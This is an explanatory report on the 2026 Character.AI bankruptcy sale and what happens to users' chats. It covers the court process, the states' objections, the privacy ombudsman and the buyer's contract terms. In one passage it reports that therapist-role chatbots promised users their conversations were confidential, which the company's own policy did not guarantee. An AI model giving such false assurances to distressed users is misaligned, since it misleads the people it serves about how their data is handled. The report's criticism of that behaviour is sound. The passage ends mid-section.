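# The December 2026 Character.AI bankruptcy auction and what happens to users' chats

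## Character.AI, its bankruptcy and how a court-supervised sale works

Character.AI is a chatbot app on which people talk with AI-generated characters. Its owner, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put the app up for auction on December 1. The winner was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company then eighteen days old. Under the sale, the buyer would also get adults' accounts and chat histories. Character Technologies promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the sale will not include the accounts of users under 18 or any data attached to them. The sale needs the bankruptcy judge's approval. As of December 6, 2026, the judge had not ruled and no chats had been transferred. The hearing opens on December 7.

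### The app and what it stores

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Users make up characters, give each one a personality and publish them for other people to talk to, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. An AI model writes the character's side of the conversation. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that people keep up a role-play with one character for weeks or months, and that the company stores every exchange on its servers. This storage is part of the product because it lets users resume a story, and it also makes a regular user's record more like a diary than a search history.

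According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the app has more than 20 million monthly users and cited Kentucky's count of more than 21.6 million US accounts, taken from the company's own records. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, an announcement from Oregon's Department of Justice, Duncan (2026) put the number of accounts registered to minors at more than 2.1 million, or about one in ten. This figure is based on registered ages, so it would miss children who entered a false birth year.

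The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes what the chats contain. Some are explicit sexual conversations, with children as well as adults. In others, users confided in characters posing as a "therapist" or a "physician" about thoughts of suicide, hurting themselves or an eating disorder. The company ties every conversation to its author's profile and to metadata about the connection, including the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection and often reveals a rough location) and possibly other location data. The chats are also stored with risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged.

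Whether a chat can be linked to its user matters about as much as its content. An anonymous paragraph about an eating disorder exposes nobody in particular, but if it is attached to a profile, an IP address and a risk score, it becomes a sensitive record about someone a stranger could probably find. Medical confidentiality law covers a real therapist's notes but generally not a conversation with a chatbot playing a therapist. That conversation is protected mostly by the company's privacy policy, along with whatever consumer and privacy law the user's state has.

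Giella reports that when the company filed for bankruptcy, it told users that this policy still applied and that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

### Lawsuits over harm to minors

The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, writes that Setzer's mental health collapsed before his death, and closely links the collapse to his romantic and sexual relationship with a character on the app. Court filings in Texas in December 2024 alleged that the chatbots had drawn other minors into harmful conversations. In January 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

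In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including Character Technologies, to detail their child safety measures and how they make money from engagement. The same year, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with characters, a step it described as "more conservative than our peers" in many respects. The restriction did not delete their earlier chats, and a year later the states still counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among those for sale.

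The settlements with families did not end the states' own cases. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a bot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. Kentucky has also sued, and the other states took their account figures from its complaint. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that both states were on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors (those with a claim to money but no collateral behind it). Colorado, which was not on the list, entered an appearance in the bankruptcy the day after the filing.

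### Why the company failed

In its public announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company described AI entertainment as "costly to develop and grow". It said that high costs, possible liability from lawsuits and regulatory attention had left it unable to generate enough cash to continue in its present form. In another filing, it cited "limited liquidity and substantial monthly cash burn" as a reason for the judge to move quickly.

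Character.AI had tried to sell itself before filing for bankruptcy. Adam Dunayer, a banker at Houlihan Lokey, the investment bank now running the sale, described the attempt in a sworn declaration that Rijo summarizes. In August 2025 the company hired a different bank, which approached about 28 potential buyers and investors. They liked the product and its devoted users, but told the bank that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". The company received one proposal, which it judged unworkable. The first bank's engagement ended in August 2026, and Houlihan Lokey took over in September.

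Dunayer wrote the declaration to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough, so he had a reason to stress how thoroughly the company had already tested the market. Still, the outcome fits his account. After 28 approaches failed over a year, the bankruptcy auction produced a winner and a runner-up for the app within two months. A bankruptcy sale can leave most of a company's legal troubles with the seller, and those troubles were what had put buyers off.

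On September 18, 2026, 24 days before the bankruptcy filing, Disney signed a two-part agreement with Character.AI. Rijo (2026) reconstructs the agreement from the court papers in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*.

In the first part, Disney required up to six key employees, including the chief executive, to accept jobs, and agreed to make offers to at least sixty more. In the end, 66 of the company's 86 employees moved to Disney. Disney estimated their pay at about $60 million a year, added a $30 million pool for those who stayed through the first and second anniversaries, and put the three-year total at about $180 million. Pay alone would come to $180 million over three years, so the estimate is either loose or assumes that some people leave. Rijo calculates the annual figure as roughly $923,000 per employee. Disney pays all of this directly to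 the employees, and none of it goes to the company or its creditors.

Under the second part, which covers technology, Disney gets a copy of the code behind the chatbot's training, safety and serving systems, plus nine patents, for $20 million. It paid $7.5 million of that before the bankruptcy. The license is perpetual and non-exclusive, so Character.AI can let others use the same technology. Disney does not get the app, the brand, the finished AI models, the user data or the chats.

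Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, cites a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could buy the technology without inheriting the lawsuits. The sequence of documents fits that account, but it would also fit a company that was running out of money anyway and chose Disney from the offers it had. According to Dunayer's declaration, the company was negotiating with two parties in September, and a committee of independent directors considered both proposals.

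After Disney hired most of the staff and licensed the code, Character.AI still had an app with millions of users, a full archive of their conversations and about twenty employees to look after both. It told users that it hoped for a bid that would keep the platform going and that it would otherwise wind the platform down.

### How a Section 363 sale runs

The company filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep running under court supervision while it restructures or sells its assets. Everything the company owns when it files, including users' chats, becomes the estate, which the company manages for the benefit of its creditors.

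A bankrupt company can continue its ordinary business without asking for permission, but it needs the judge's approval under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code to sell assets outside that business. These sales attract buyers because the assets can pass "free and clear", without the seller's debts and most claims against the seller. People with claims against the old company then seek payment from the sale money, not from the new owner.

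In a court-supervised sale, the company first asks the judge to approve bidding procedures, which set the deadlines and define a proper bid. Character Technologies filed its request on October 13, and the judge granted it on November 4. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) gives the resulting schedule. The company posted the notice on its blog for users and anyone else with a stake in the case.

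The company also usually lines up a stalking horse bidder, whose signed offer sets the minimum that others must beat. This guards against an auction with no bidders. Rivals normally have to beat the offer by a margin, partly because the stalking horse often receives a fee if it loses. Disney was the stalking horse for the technology license, and under the terms the company proposed in October, a rival needed to bid at least $21.7 million to top Disney's $20 million. The procedures also allowed stalking horses for the other assets, which is how Smirks and Pangs entered with a $10 million offer for the app and its user data.

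Anyone who opposes the sale must file a written objection with specific grounds and send copies to the main parties, including the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases. In Character.AI's case, the general deadline for objections was November 18, and bids were due at noon on November 24.

If more than one proper bid arrives, the company holds an auction and picks the winner. It can choose a lower bid that is better in other ways, since the notice refers to "higher or otherwise better offers". A bid can be better because it is more certain to close or less likely to lead to a court fight. In principle, a buyer's promises about user data could also count in its favor. The company also names the runner-up as a backup bidder, who is entitled to buy if the winner's deal falls through. The backup bidder for the app is Immersive Holdings LLC.

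After the auction, a narrower window for objections opens. It covers how the company ran the auction, any changes to a stalking horse's contract and, if the winner was not already a stalking horse, the winner's identity and ability to perform. Smirks and Pangs was a stalking horse, so on a plain reading nobody can use this window to object to its identity. People can still object to changes in its contract, and at least the price has changed. The company puts the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million.

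At the sale hearing, the judge listens to the company, the buyer and any objectors, then decides whether to sign a sale order, which approves the sale and sets its conditions. Bankruptcy judges mostly defer on price to a company that can show a sound business reason and a fair process, but the statute sets a separate test for personal data.

The last step is closing, when the buyer pays and the assets are transferred. Until then the chats stay with the estate, even if the judge has approved the sale. The company expects to close both sales around December 31. Disney's contract originally set December 17 as the last date for closing, so the parties have presumably agreed to extend that deadline or will need to.

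### The rule on personal data

Section 363(b)(1) is the provision that lets a bankrupt company sell property outside its ordinary business, after notice and a hearing. It contains an exception for customer data, which applies if the company gave individuals a privacy policy that prohibits transferring personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties, and if that policy was in effect on the day the bankruptcy began. For Character.AI that day is October 12, 2026. Where the exception applies, the company may sell the information only if one of these conditions holds:

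- (A) the sale is consistent with the policy; or
- (B) the court approves the sale after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman and after notice and a hearing. The judge must give "due consideration to the facts, circumstances, and conditions" of the sale, and must find that nobody has shown that it would violate applicable law outside bankruptcy.

The court has ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises courts on sales of consumers' personal data.

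Whether a sale meets condition (A) depends heavily on how the company's privacy policy is worded. If the policy reserves the right to pass on data when the business is sold, the company can sell in bankruptcy and still comply with the policy's written terms. The attorneys general point to statements by Character.AI that it would not sell users' personal information. The company replies that "this transaction is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", since Smirks and Pangs will run the app and existing users will keep access to their chats. That may help it argue that the transfer fits its policy, but the statute still applies because it has no exemption for buyers who keep the business going.

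The last clause of condition (B) is odd because the judge only has to find that no one has shown the sale to be unlawful, not that it is lawful. If nobody objects, that finding is close to automatic. It becomes much harder when the objectors are 42 attorneys general, whose offices enforce the state privacy and consumer protection laws in question.

It is also unclear how much of a chat the rule covers. Section 101(41A) of the Bankruptcy Code defines personally identifiable information as a consumer's name, home address, email address, home telephone number, Social Security number or credit card number, if the consumer gave it to the company to get a product or service. When one of those is attached, the definition also covers birth dates and any other information whose disclosure would lead to someone contacting or identifying the person. Chat logs are not listed, but a log tied to an email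 address and full of details about the user's school and family very likely qualifies as other identifying information. The argument is weaker for a log stripped of its account details, even though the text may be just as intimate.

### Timeline of the case

The case is In re Character Technologies, Inc., No. 26-11603, before Judge Brendan L. Shannon in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware.

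- **August 2025:** The company hires its first bank to look for a buyer or investor.
- **September 18, 2026:** Disney and the company sign their agreement on staff and technology.
- **October 12:** The company files for Chapter 11.
- **October 13:** The company signs the stalking horse contract with Disney and asks for bidding procedures; Judge Shannon receives the case.
- **October 14:** A coalition of attorneys general files a notice reserving the right to object to any sale.
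- **November 4:** The judge approves the bidding procedures and Disney's role as stalking horse.
- **November 11:** The states object to the Disney license, by Giella's dating; Duncan, writing on November 23, places the objection "earlier this week".
- **November 13:** Smirks and Pangs incorporates in Delaware.
- **November 14:** The company names Smirks and Pangs as its choice of stalking horse for the app and user data.
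- **November 16:** Smirks and Pangs signs the $10 million contract, with a $1 million deposit due two days later, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.
- **November 18:** The general deadline for objections passes.
- **November 23:** Forty-two attorneys general object to the sale of the app and its chats.
- **November 24:** Bids are due.
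- **Week of November 23:** The judge approves Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse on condition that the company name its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.
- **December 1:** The company holds the auction.
- **December 2:** The company announces the winners and says that no under-18 accounts or data will transfer.
- **December 7 and 8:** Sale hearing, originally due on December 3 and 4.
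- **About December 31:** Expected closing, if the judge approves.

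## The October objections and the appointment of a privacy ombudsman

The first round of objections ran from October 14 to November 4, 2026, before anyone had publicly offered to buy the chats. Disney was the only bidder on record, and its contract excluded user data. The objections from the states and the U.S. Trustee concerned the rules under which someone else might buy the rest, and whether an independent privacy expert should examine such a sale first. They got the expert but lost most of what they asked for on the rules.

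### The states' notice and its nine conditions

On October 14, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a 28-page notice with the court. They told the company and any buyer which regulatory problems a sale would have to address and reserved the right to object later, but did not ask for a ruling. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that three exhibits brought the filing to more than 300 pages: Kentucky's complaint against the company, a petition by Pennsylvania's medical board and a lawsuit filed in Texas in 2024. Eleven states did not sign, including Texas and Florida, although Florida later joined the notice separately.

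Several states had begun investigating Character.AI after a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024, and believed they had found violations of consumer protection and privacy law. They had been working with the company on terms to fix the problems but, as Bot Mutiny quotes them, "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. After a sale, the company would no longer own the app, so the states addressed the demands in their notice to the next owner.

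In Bot Mutiny's account of the notice, the states wanted:

1. age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user declares;
2. restrictions on open-ended chats with minors;
3. removal of characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys;
4. safeguards for users in crisis;
5. a privacy program;
6. advertising opt-outs that work across a user's devices;
7. no training or fine-tuning of models on chats beyond what users and parents had validly consented to;
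8. a chance for all users to delete their data before any sale;
9. an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

Five of these govern how a buyer would run the app. The other four concern data: the privacy program, the advertising opt-outs, the limit on training and the chance to delete data.

The company had already told users that they could delete their accounts, so the deletion condition would help mainly if the company also gave everyone clear warning of a sale and time to act. The chats of anyone who missed the warning would still go to the buyer. The limit on training could be a greater burden on a buyer, since a large archive of conversations is useful for improving a chatbot. How much training it would rule out depends on what users agreed to in the privacy policy.

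The states' terms would bind a buyer only if the buyer accepted them by contract or the judge wrote them into the sale order. Without either, a state could still sue the new owner for its own violations, because a free and clear sale removes only old claims.

The states also argued that a chat history can reveal enough about a person's job, living arrangements and location to identify that person, which makes "traditional methods of deidentification impossible in such cases". If so, the logs would not be anonymous even after names and email addresses were deleted, and they might still count as personally identifiable information under the Bankruptcy Code.

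The states also claimed that minors had used the app widely "without adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025", so the company had probably labeled a good deal of children's data as adult data. The company promised in December to keep under-18 accounts out of the sale, but it can only hold back the accounts it recognizes as belonging to minors.

For the same reason, the states gave the company limited credit for ending open-ended chats for under-18s. The restriction applied only to users the company had correctly identified as minors, and it did not cover a feature called Stories. Because it was voluntary, a buyer could also drop it.

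### The argument over Disney's terms

On October 23, 31 states and the District of Columbia filed a formal objection to the proposed bidding rules, mostly on financial grounds. The rules would give Disney a $700,000 fee if it lost and require any rival to offer at least $21.7 million. Disney had paid part of its $20 million price before the bankruptcy, so its deal would bring in less than that in new cash. *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports the states' argument that bids as low as $15.2 million would leave the estate better off than Disney's, yet the rules would exclude them.

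Eight more states signed on October 28. They pointed out that Disney would keep the people it had hired even if a competitor won the license (Rijo, 2026, *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*). A rival would be paying more for code written by people who now worked for Disney.

This would not have protected any chats, but it shows that the coalition had a second interest in the case. Kentucky and Pennsylvania were also creditors of the company, so they stood to gain from a high price, while privacy conditions on the user data would probably lower the price of the app. The states were able to pursue both aims in October because the expensive item then for sale contained no user data.

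### The U.S. Trustee's objection

The U.S. Trustee raised the privacy argument in a formal objection on October 27. The Trustee accepted that the Disney deal did not appear to include personal data. But the company was offering substantially all of its assets, including the platform and customer data, and the Trustee wrote that no sale of customer data could go ahead "absent the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman".

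Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the Trustee's filing put the app's audience at about 12 million monthly users (the states had said more than 20 million). Active users spent an average of two hours a day on the app. The data included names, phone numbers, dates of birth, payment details, photos and chats, some of it about health and some from minors. Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) quotes the Trustee's standard for an ombudsman's review, which should cover "any information users would reasonably expect to be private" and check whether selling it would comply with the policy, users' opt-outs and the law.

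The Trustee cited the chatbots' own replies as evidence of what users expected. One character, asked whether it would share what a user told it, answered, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Another said it would share nothing "unless you give the okay".

Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, got the first of these replies from a character posing as a therapist, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The states included it in their notice, and the Trustee relayed it from that notice to the court. There is reason to think the reply was typical. In a January 2026 report, the federation described testing five of the app's most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters, and all five told the researcher that the conversation was confidential.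 Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*, adds that the federation sent the judge that report in November, with a letter about the sensitivity of the chats.

Still, a character's promise of confidentiality probably does little to trigger section 363(b)(1), which concerns the privacy policy that the company itself gave to users. An AI model playing a therapist tends to produce what a therapist would say, and nobody at the company wrote those replies as terms of service. The replies are more useful under state consumer protection law, where the question is usually whether a business misled its customers. A company would have difficulty defending itself there if it let a product promise confidentiality to people in distress while reserving the right to disclose their data in its written terms.

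On October 29, the 39 states and the District of Columbia adopted the Trustee's objection in full and called an ombudsman necessary. Two weeks earlier, they had only reserved the right to ask for one. They also complained that it was not "readily apparent" from the sale motion that the company wanted to sell the whole platform as well as the Disney license. Rijo (2026), in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*, singles out this complaint as new. A user who read about the case in October could easily have concluded that only technology was for sale.

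### What the privacy policy permits

The company answered the objections on October 27. It mainly argued that the law did not require an ombudsman because the privacy policy in effect on the filing date allowed it to sell and transfer user data. It also said that Disney was not buying personally identifiable information and that the company did not have the money to support a much longer process. However, it was willing to consent to an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances" and was already negotiating with the Trustee.

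The policy in effect on October 12 dated from July 1, 2026. Under the heading "Business Transfers", the company reserved the right to "disclose certain information" while negotiating or closing a merger, a financing, a sale of its assets or a takeover of some or all of its business.

The Trustee called this "ambiguous" because the company had written that it may "disclose" personal information but had not mentioned transferring or selling it. The objection has some merit, since a company in merger talks often shows its records to a prospective buyer, and the reference to negotiations fits that kind of disclosure. "Certain information" is also vague, and a user could read the clause without guessing that it covered two years of role-play with a fictional boyfriend.

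The company's reading has more support in the text, however. The clause applies to the closing of an asset sale as well as to the talks beforehand, and at closing the obvious recipient of the data is the buyer. Section 363(b)(1) also favors the company, because its restriction applies only if the policy prohibits a transfer, and an unclear permission is not a prohibition. Bot Mutiny took the same view in October, arguing that Character.AI had made no promise of the kind the law protects. The states' best reply is that the company said elsewhere that it would not sell users' personal information. The strength of that reply depends on whether those statements are part of the policy and whether handing data to a new owner counts as selling it.

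The Trustee was also suspicious of the timing. The company had updated the policy on July 1 while it was "apparently actively seeking to sell its assets". The Trustee wanted it to account for earlier versions, including whether they mentioned a sale and how it had told users about changes. If the company had added the sale clause only three months before filing for bankruptcy, people who had confided in the app for years could reasonably have said they never agreed to it.

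The July update did not introduce the core of the "Business Transfers" clause, which makes that suspicion hard to sustain. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) describes the earlier policy, dated August 27, 2025, from a copy that the Internet Archive saved in June 2026. That version also has a "Business Transfers" clause, with the same phrase about disclosing "certain information" in connection with a sale of company assets.

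But August 2025 was also when the company hired its first bank to look for a buyer. Both versions therefore date from the period when it was seeking a buyer, and neither shows what someone who joined in 2023 had agreed to. Such clauses are common in privacy policies, and this policy may well have had one from the start. The Trustee's request for the full history was a reasonable way to find out.

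Even a clear clause doesn't settle how much the policy would protect users after a sale. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that a buyer would inherit the old policy but could change its practices if users consented, and that some users might agree in return for incentives. Saubestre thought users should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. That would reverse the default in the states' deletion condition, under which chats go to the buyer unless a user acts. Most people ignore such requests, so an opt-in rule would also drastically shrink the archive, and a buyer would presumably pay less for it.

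### The October 30 hearing and the November 4 order

Judge Shannon heard the dispute on October 30. In a November 3 filing, the company's lawyers wrote that the court had "indicated that it would overrule the Objections" and approve the bidding rules after some revisions. This is the winning side's account, but the objectors saw the revised order and, apart from Florida, did not oppose its wording. They would probably have challenged a false description of the hearing.

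The judge did not require the company to engage a privacy ombudsman but "strongly encourage[d]" it to consider doing so, according to a report by the regulatory news service MLex cited in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*.

The judge signed the order on November 4. Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, compared the version that the company submitted the day before with its October draft. Disney kept its fee and the $21.7 million floor. The objectors gained some time:

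| Step | October proposal | November 4 order |
|---|---|---|
| Bids due | November 20 | November 24 |
| Auction | November 23 | December 1 |
| Sale hearing | November 24 | December 3 and 4 |

The company also removed a clause that would have counted creditors' silence as agreement to the sale. The removal mattered because the case involved millions of users, many of whom had never heard of the bankruptcy.

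The order overruled the objections to the bidding process "with prejudice", meaning that the objectors could not raise them again in this court. It allowed objections to the sale itself until November 18. The company posted the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* on its blog on November 5, so a user who read it that day had thirteen days to file a written objection with the clerk in Wilmington.

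The order's most important provision for the chats was its procedure for naming further stalking horses. The company had until November 14 to name one for the assets that Disney did not want. Opponents then had until the evening of November 18 to object, and if nobody did, the designation would take effect without a hearing. On November 14, the company named Smirks and Pangs for the app and its user data.

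On November 5, the company filed a 48-page template for the contract that a buyer of the remaining assets would sign. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the states' nine conditions in it. The company had no obligation to include them, and a template that leaves the price and the list of assets blank is a poor guide to a final deal.

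One clause in the template did, however, cover opposition from the states. Sale contracts commonly let a buyer withdraw if something goes badly wrong with the business before closing. The template excluded objections and investigations by attorneys general from the events that trigger this right, so a buyer who signed it accepted the risk that the states might fight the sale.

### The privacy ombudsman

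Under Section 332 of the Bankruptcy Code, the judge orders the U.S. Trustee to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, who must have no stake in the case. The appointment must come at least seven days before the sale hearing. The deadline was November 17 under the October calendar and became November 26 when the hearing moved to December 3.

The court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman sometime between the October 30 hearing and November 18, when Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, announced it in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). He said the Trustee had selected Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert.

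Rayfield credited the states' urging, as did Alaska's acting attorney general, Cori Mills, in Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states had asked for an ombudsman, but the U.S. Trustee had made the formal request first. The company had said in October that it might consent, and the judge had then pressed it to reconsider. By mid-November the company also had a preferred bidder for the user data, so it could no longer say that the buyer was not taking personal information, as it had said about Disney. With 40 attorneys general waiting for a reason to object, agreeing to an ombudsman was probably cheaper than fighting over one.

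The judge could have appointed the ombudsman without accepting the Trustee's reading of the privacy policy. The law requires an ombudsman when a sale would break the policy, but a judge can also order one when it would not. The judge did so in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, which filed in 2022, even though the sale complied with Celsius's policy. Character.AI and the states can therefore still dispute in December whether the policy permits the transfer.

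Thompson's task is broader than the statute requires. Oregon says the review covers the sale of accounts, chats or other sensitive data about users, as well as "AI-related assets and platform operations". Thompson can therefore examine the chats without first deciding whether a log stripped of its account details counts as personally identifiable information. The wording also covers the AI models, which matters if the company trained them on users' conversations.

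Before the company sells any assets, the ombudsman, Thompson, is to file reports that identify privacy problems and propose protections. This timing comes from a release by North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Thompson can advise the judge but cannot block the sale or impose terms on the buyer. The judge decides how much of the advice to put into the sale order.

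Thompson had little time to prepare it. Oregon's announcement came fifteen days before the date then set for the hearing, which was later moved back four days to December 7. In that time Thompson had to assess the transfer of chats from more than 21 million US accounts to a company that was less than a week old at the time of the announcement. Character Technologies had named that company as the bidder only four days before the announcement, and the auction on December 1 then changed the price.

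## The $10 million contract and its terms on users' chats

Smirks and Pangs signed its $10 million contract for the app, the AI models and the user data on November 16, 2026. Character Technologies filed it with the court the same day as Docket No. 179, and the attorneys general criticized this version a week later. The contract did not commit the buyer to any particular treatment of users' chats after the sale, but it made the purchase depend on the judge signing a sale order with particular wording. That wording would determine much of what users could later demand from the new owner.

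### From the blank form to the signed contract

The contract was based on the company's November 5 template, which contained none of the states' nine conditions. The buyer would take whatever it chose "as is", and Rijo notes that it would have almost no right to complain after closing.

A buyer who takes assets "as is" accepts the risk of defects, such as a broken chair in a lot of office furniture. In an archive of private conversations, a hidden defect is more likely to be a legal one. The company may have collected a child's chats without a parent's permission, or made users a promise that makes it unlawful to pass their data on.

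Smirks and Pangs got more written assurances from the company than the template agreement contained. The signed agreement is 60 pages long, compared with 48 for the template, and the company filed a marked-up comparison of the two. Rijo found new statements by the company about users' privacy consents, age checks, minors and state attorneys general. The states had raised the same subjects in October, but they wanted rules for the next owner, while the new statements assure the buyer about the company's own business.

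Opponents had two days to work through all this before the November 18 deadline for objecting to Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse.

### What the buyer gets

The company had published the list of assets two days before the signing. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, describes a schedule that covers:

- the website and apps, the brand and nine patents;
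- all the AI models and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training);
- users' account information and the content of their chats;
- advertising and analytics data, and the accounts through which the company earns money from other firms' ads;
- 55 contracts with other businesses.

The user data includes records of what people consented to, which ads they opted out of and how the company checked their ages. A buyer would need those records to honor old opt-outs, but the contract does not commit this buyer to using them that way.

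The breadth of the list supports the company's argument that it is selling a business, not just data. The buyer also gets the chats together with models it could train on them and advertising accounts it could use to make money from the users who wrote them. Someone who bought only the chats would have to build or rent the rest.

In return, Smirks and Pangs offered the $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities, including "cure costs", the overdue bills that must be paid before a bankrupt company's contracts can pass to a new owner. The cash comes to about 46 cents for each of the 21.6 million US accounts, assuming the models, the brand and the patents are worth nothing.

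### Statements that expire at closing

Lawyers call a seller's statements about its business "representations". In an ordinary sale, the buyer can usually refuse to complete the purchase if an important representation turns out to be false before closing. If the buyer discovers the problem afterwards, it can often claim some of its money back.

Under this contract the representations expire at closing, so the buyer loses the second protection. If a court found in March 2027 that Character Technologies never had valid consent for a large group of users, Smirks and Pangs could not recover anything from the company based on its statements about consent. Terms like this are common in bankruptcy sales because the seller will soon pay the purchase money to creditors, who do not want the buyer trying to reclaim it.

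Users probably could never have enforced these statements, since they are not parties to the contract. They might still have benefited indirectly, because a buyer that can recover its losses has a reason to look for data it should not have received and to complain when it finds some. After closing, Smirks and Pangs would bear the whole cost of any such discovery, so it might prefer not to look.

The expiry also helps explain why the buyer cared so much about the judge's order. A promise from a company that is winding up isn't worth much, but a court order can protect the buyer against people who never signed the contract, including users with grievances about old chats.

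### What the judge's order has to contain

Three of the buyer's requirements for the sale order bear directly on the chats, all of them in Rijo's account of the contract.

The order must approve the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Users are third parties because the contract is between the company and the buyer. The word "further" is consistent with the company's position that its privacy policy already permits the transfer.

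This wording would rule out an opt-in, but it seems compatible with the states' milder request that users get a chance to delete their data before the sale. The company could email every user a deletion link and a deadline, then transfer whatever was left without asking for consent. So the buyer's terms are not a good excuse for failing to warn users.

**No liability for the past.** The judge must find that the buyer is not liable for "any user interactions" with Character.AI that took place before closing. Without this protection, a company that buys a business and keeps running it can sometimes be sued over what the previous owner did. Character.AI's chatbots have been the subject of wrongful death suits, so this is probably the most valuable thing the buyer gets from the bankruptcy court.

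The strength of that protection may depend on whether people heard about the sale. In 2016 a federal appeals court let car owners sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite a sale order of this kind, because the old company had not properly notified them. Character Technologies did not regard its users as creditors and planned to notify them through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). That may be adequate for users the company cannot identify, but it is harder to defend for users whose email addresses the company is selling.

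The clause covers interactions before closing, but not everything anyone later does with the records of those interactions. If the new owner leaked a 2024 conversation in 2027, the leak would be the new owner's own act and fall outside the clause. A new conversation in 2027 with a character created in 2023 would also fall outside it.

The order must not impose any obligation on the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, that it has not agreed to. This restriction would cover anything the privacy ombudsman recommends on retention, training or resale.

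The parties cannot dictate what Judge Shannon signs, but under the clause, if the judge adds a condition the buyer dislikes, the buyer can either accept it or refuse to close. That gives the buyer some leverage over an estate that needs the money, but less than it had in November, because there is now a backup bidder. The buyer has also shown that it will compromise, by raising its price after November and accepting a deal without the under-18 accounts.

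### When the buyer can walk away

The buyer can leave the deal if the sale order lacks the required wording, and this is the exit that matters most for the chats. The buyer can also leave if the sale doesn't close in time. The template set that deadline at December 17, and the signed contract moved it to December 31. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company expected to close "on or about" that day. Unless the parties have extended the deadline, the schedule has no spare time, and a judge who wanted a few more weeks to consider the ombudsman's advice would need the buyer's cooperation.

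Under the template's terms, Smirks and Pangs could withdraw from the contract if the 42 attorneys general who had objected persuaded the judge to write their demands into the order, but not merely because they had objected.

The buyer owed a $1 million deposit by November 18. In such sales, the seller normally keeps the deposit if the buyer backs out and returns it if a condition of the deal isn't met. That gives Smirks and Pangs a reason to describe any withdrawal as a problem with the order. The deposit was a tenth of the original cash price and, if nobody has increased it, is now only about 4 percent of the current price.

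Under the contract, the buyer would also have received $350,000, or 3.5 percent of the price, if the company had sold the assets to someone else.

### One user's chats, before and after closing

Ruth is an imaginary 41-year-old user who opened an account with her email address in 2023. She spent much of 2024 talking to a therapist character about her drinking and her marriage. She has not used the app since, and she does not read the company's blog.

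Until October 12, 2026, Character Technologies held users' chats under two sets of terms, one of which was the privacy policy, which had a clause on business transfers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general, the policy also told users that the company did not sell personal information. If that statement was in the version in force on October 12, it would strengthen the states' case.

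The other was the terms of service, which heavily favored the company. ConductAtlas' *Perpetual Irrevocable Content License*, an entry in an online catalogue of companies' terms, describes a permanent license over everything users submit or generate, including their conversations. The company could use Ruth's chats to train AI models or promote the service, and she could not withdraw permission. The terms also capped the company's liability to her at $100 or whatever she had paid.

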